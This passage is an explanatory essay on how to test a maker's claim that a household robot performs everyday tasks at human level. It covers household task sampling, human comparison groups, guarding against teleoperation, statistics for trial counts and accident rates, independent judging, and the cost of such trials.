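The next step is to define the task population, the full set of tasks that the claim covers. A tester could ask 1,000 households to keep a two-week diary of every job that an adult without special training did at home. The diaries would show which jobs to include in the test and how often each should come up. They should also record the exact wording of requests, because "sort that out before Dad gets up" is a harder instruction than "wash three cups". The maker can exclude stairs or pets as long as the claim states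 the exclusion.

After the maker has handed over the robot, the tester draws homes at random from an address list and tasks at random from the diaries. This prevents the maker from preparing for particular kitchens. Some bias remains, because people who agree to let a robot in may have tidier homes or more patience than their neighbours. The tester should at least report how many households refused.

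### People who do the same tasks, and permitted help

For comparison, adults who have never seen the home should attempt the same tasks there with the same instructions. The tester has to restore the room between attempts and vary whether the person or the robot goes first. Because both are tested in the same homes, a badly lit kitchen or a jammed drawer counts against people as well as the robot.

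The robot and the person should get the same help. If the person may ask the owner one question per task, the robot may too. Nobody may guide the robot's arm. The tester should also decide beforehand whether a second attempt counts.

Teleoperation is harder to rule out. A robot may send its camera images to a data centre, and a judge watching the robot can't tell whether a person at the data centre is controlling it. One solution is to run the maker's software on computers that the tester controls. If the maker won't allow this, the tester could record all the robot's connections and station an observer at the data centre. The robot would fail any task in which a remote person took over.

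### How many trials

Suppose the maker claims that the robot succeeds at least 95 percent of the time, and the tester wants 95 percent confidence. This means that a robot whose true success rate is below 95 percent should have less than a 5 percent chance of passing. If the tester allows no failures, the number of independent trials *n* must satisfy

$$0.95^n \le 0.05, \qquad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.95} \approx 58.4.$$

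The robot therefore has to complete 59 trials without a failure. A robot that succeeds 99 percent of the time would still fail this test almost half the time. The tester can let more good robots pass, without making the test easier for bad ones, by running more trials and allowing a few failures.

| Failures allowed | Independent trials needed | Chance that a 99 percent robot passes (%) |
|---|---|---|
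| 0 | 59 | 55 |
| 1 | 93 | 76 |
| 2 | 124 | 87 |
| 4 | 181 | 96 |

Trials in the same home are not independent, though. If the cupboards in one flat have handles that the robot can't grip, it will fail at putting away plates, fetching a pan and finding the coffee. Statisticians measure this with a correlation, where 0 means that the result of one task tells you nothing about the others in that home, and 1 means that the robot either does every task in a home or none. With *k* homes, *m* tasks in each and a correlation of ρ, the trials are worth about

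$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{km}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. Take 12 homes, ten tasks in each, and an assumed correlation of 0.3. The 120 tasks then count as 120 / 3.7, or about 32 independent trials. Even if the robot did all 120 perfectly, the tester could conclude only that its success rate was at least about 91 percent.

The tester has to visit more homes, because adding tasks in the same 12 would not be enough. At this correlation, the tasks in one home count as at most 3.3 independent trials, however many there are, so 12 homes give at most 40. Ten tasks in each of 22 homes would be enough. Two tasks in each of 39 homes would also be enough, and would take 78 tasks instead of 220 but require visiting 17 more homes.

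The correlation of 0.3 is a guess. If it were 0.1, the original 120 tasks would count as 63 independent trials, and 12 homes would be enough. A small pilot study could give a better estimate, which the tester should publish before the main test starts.

### Is the pass mark arbitrary?

A 95 percent pass mark is arbitrary in that a robot scoring 94.9 percent is hardly different from one scoring 95.1, but the same is true of pass marks in driving tests. A pass mark is still useful if the tester sets it before seeing the results and can give a reason for it.

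One possible reason is how much failure a household will put up with. A robot that does 20 jobs a day and succeeds at 95 percent of them will fail about once a day. If the household would accept only one failure a week, the robot needs a success rate of about 99.3 percent, and it would have to complete about 418 independent trials without a failure to show that.

The pass mark can also be based on what people can do, which suits embodied AGI better because the claim is about human level. A flat 95 percent could be too strict, since one person working alone succeeded 93 percent of the time in Meta's study of simulated housework. The tester can fix this by having three adults try each task in the home, counting only the tasks that at least two of them complete, and requiring the robot to complete 95 percent of those. Publishing the result for every task would let readers apply a different pass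 mark.

The maker might prefer to claim that its robot is at most 5 percentage points worse than people overall. This claim requires a larger test because the tester has to estimate two success rates. If the true success rate is 95 percent for both the robot and the people, the tester would need about 235 independent trials of each for an 80 percent chance of supporting the claim. Testing both on the same tasks in the same homes would reduce this number somewhat.

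### Serious accidents

The tester should count dangerous mistakes separately from ordinary failures. The rules could end the test after any scald, fire or blow to the head, whatever the success rate, and require near misses to be reported.

A test of 220 tasks can't show that a robot is safe, though it can expose a dangerous one. If a robot has no serious accidents in *n* independent tasks, its true accident rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, with 95 percent confidence. For 220 tasks, that is about 1.4 percent. At that rate, a robot doing 20 jobs a day would have a serious accident about every four days. To show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, the tester would need about 30,000 tasks without a serious accident.

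No one will run 30,000 trials before the first sale, so testers and makers will need other evidence. Testers can stage hazards with dummies instead of children, and makers can start with supervised use and publish every injury. Waymo, which operates driverless cars, already compares its crash rates with those of human drivers. Until a household robot has a comparable record, its maker can claim that it is capable, but not that it is safe to leave alone with a four-year-old.

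### Who judges, and what the claim looks like

The judges should have no financial stake in the result, which rules out the maker's staff, its investors and its competitors. They can inspect the kitchen blind, without knowing whether the robot or the person cleaned it, if the cleaner leaves before they come in. Politeness can't be judged blind in this way, so the household should rate both helpers against its written rules.

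The maker must agree in advance that the judges will publish every trial, including the ones that it would like to call technical faults. Otherwise it could run the test five times and announce the best result. With all this settled, the claim might read:

> Release 4 of our software, with its memory switched on, controls our two-armed robot without remote help. In homes in Leeds that it has never entered, it completes at least 95 percent of the everyday tasks that most adults new to the home can complete. It may ask the owner one question per task. We exclude stairs, pets and repairs.

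This claim is much narrower than "AGI has arrived". A robot could pass in Leeds and fail in Lagos, where kitchens, food and manners differ, and the maker would then have to widen the population and test again. Some people would refuse to call a machine general if it could not climb stairs, but they would know exactly what they were disagreeing about.

### What it would cost

Robot trials are slow and expensive compared with running a model on puzzles. GPT-6 Astra took four hours and $55 in computing to put a pen in a holder. At that rather pessimistic rate, ten tasks in each of 22 homes would cost $12,100 and take one robot 880 hours, or 37 days without a break. ARC Prize paid its human participants $115 for a 90-minute session, plus bonuses. At the same basic rate, having three adults attempt each of the 220 tasks would cost about $25,000 if each attempt took half an hour.

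Transport, insurance, technicians, repairs and payments to the households would probably cost more than either. Even if the whole test cost $1 million, that would be about a millionth of OpenAI's valuation. A company that is telling investors it has reached AGI has less reason than a university laboratory to skip the test because of its cost.

Rejecting a bad robot also costs little. If the tester allows no failures, the test can stop at the first one, and a robot that succeeds 61 percent of the time would on average fail by its third task. Only makers whose robots keep succeeding pay the full cost. A maker that wanted a better chance of passing could pay for 67 homes instead of 22, which by the same approximation would let its robot fail about 15 of 670 tasks and still pass.
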